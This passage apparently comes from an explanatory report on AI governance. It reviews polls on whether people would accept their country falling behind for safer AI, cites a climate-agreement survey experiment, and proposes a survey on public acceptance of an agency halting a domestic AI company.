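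Polls about falling behind other countries come closest to measuring what people would give up for safer AI. According to Digi24, majorities in several of the six countries would accept their own country falling behind if that meant a safer approach to AI. Trump's voters are more divided. Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, reports that 44 per cent of them favoured a pause and 40 per cent wanted development to continue, while nearly half thought the United States should not fall behind even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that slightly under half of Americans rated competing with China as very or extremely important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. These answers suggest that many people would accept some loss of advantage, but the loss was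 hypothetical, and no pollster told respondents that they would personally bear it.

In 2013 the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve reported an experiment on public support for climate agreements in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. People were more willing to support an agreement if it cost less, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. If the same is true of AI agreements, Arcadians would be more likely to tolerate a halt that applied to every country than one that stopped their company while a foreign rival carried on.

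Researchers could test this before any agency exists. They could tell respondents in the United States and China that an agency had stopped a company in their own country, and ask whether their government should obey. They could vary how many jobs were lost and whether rivals had stopped too, and show some respondents a statement from their president denouncing the order. The survey would measure only what people say, and people who accepted a seven-day pause might not accept its tenth renewal.
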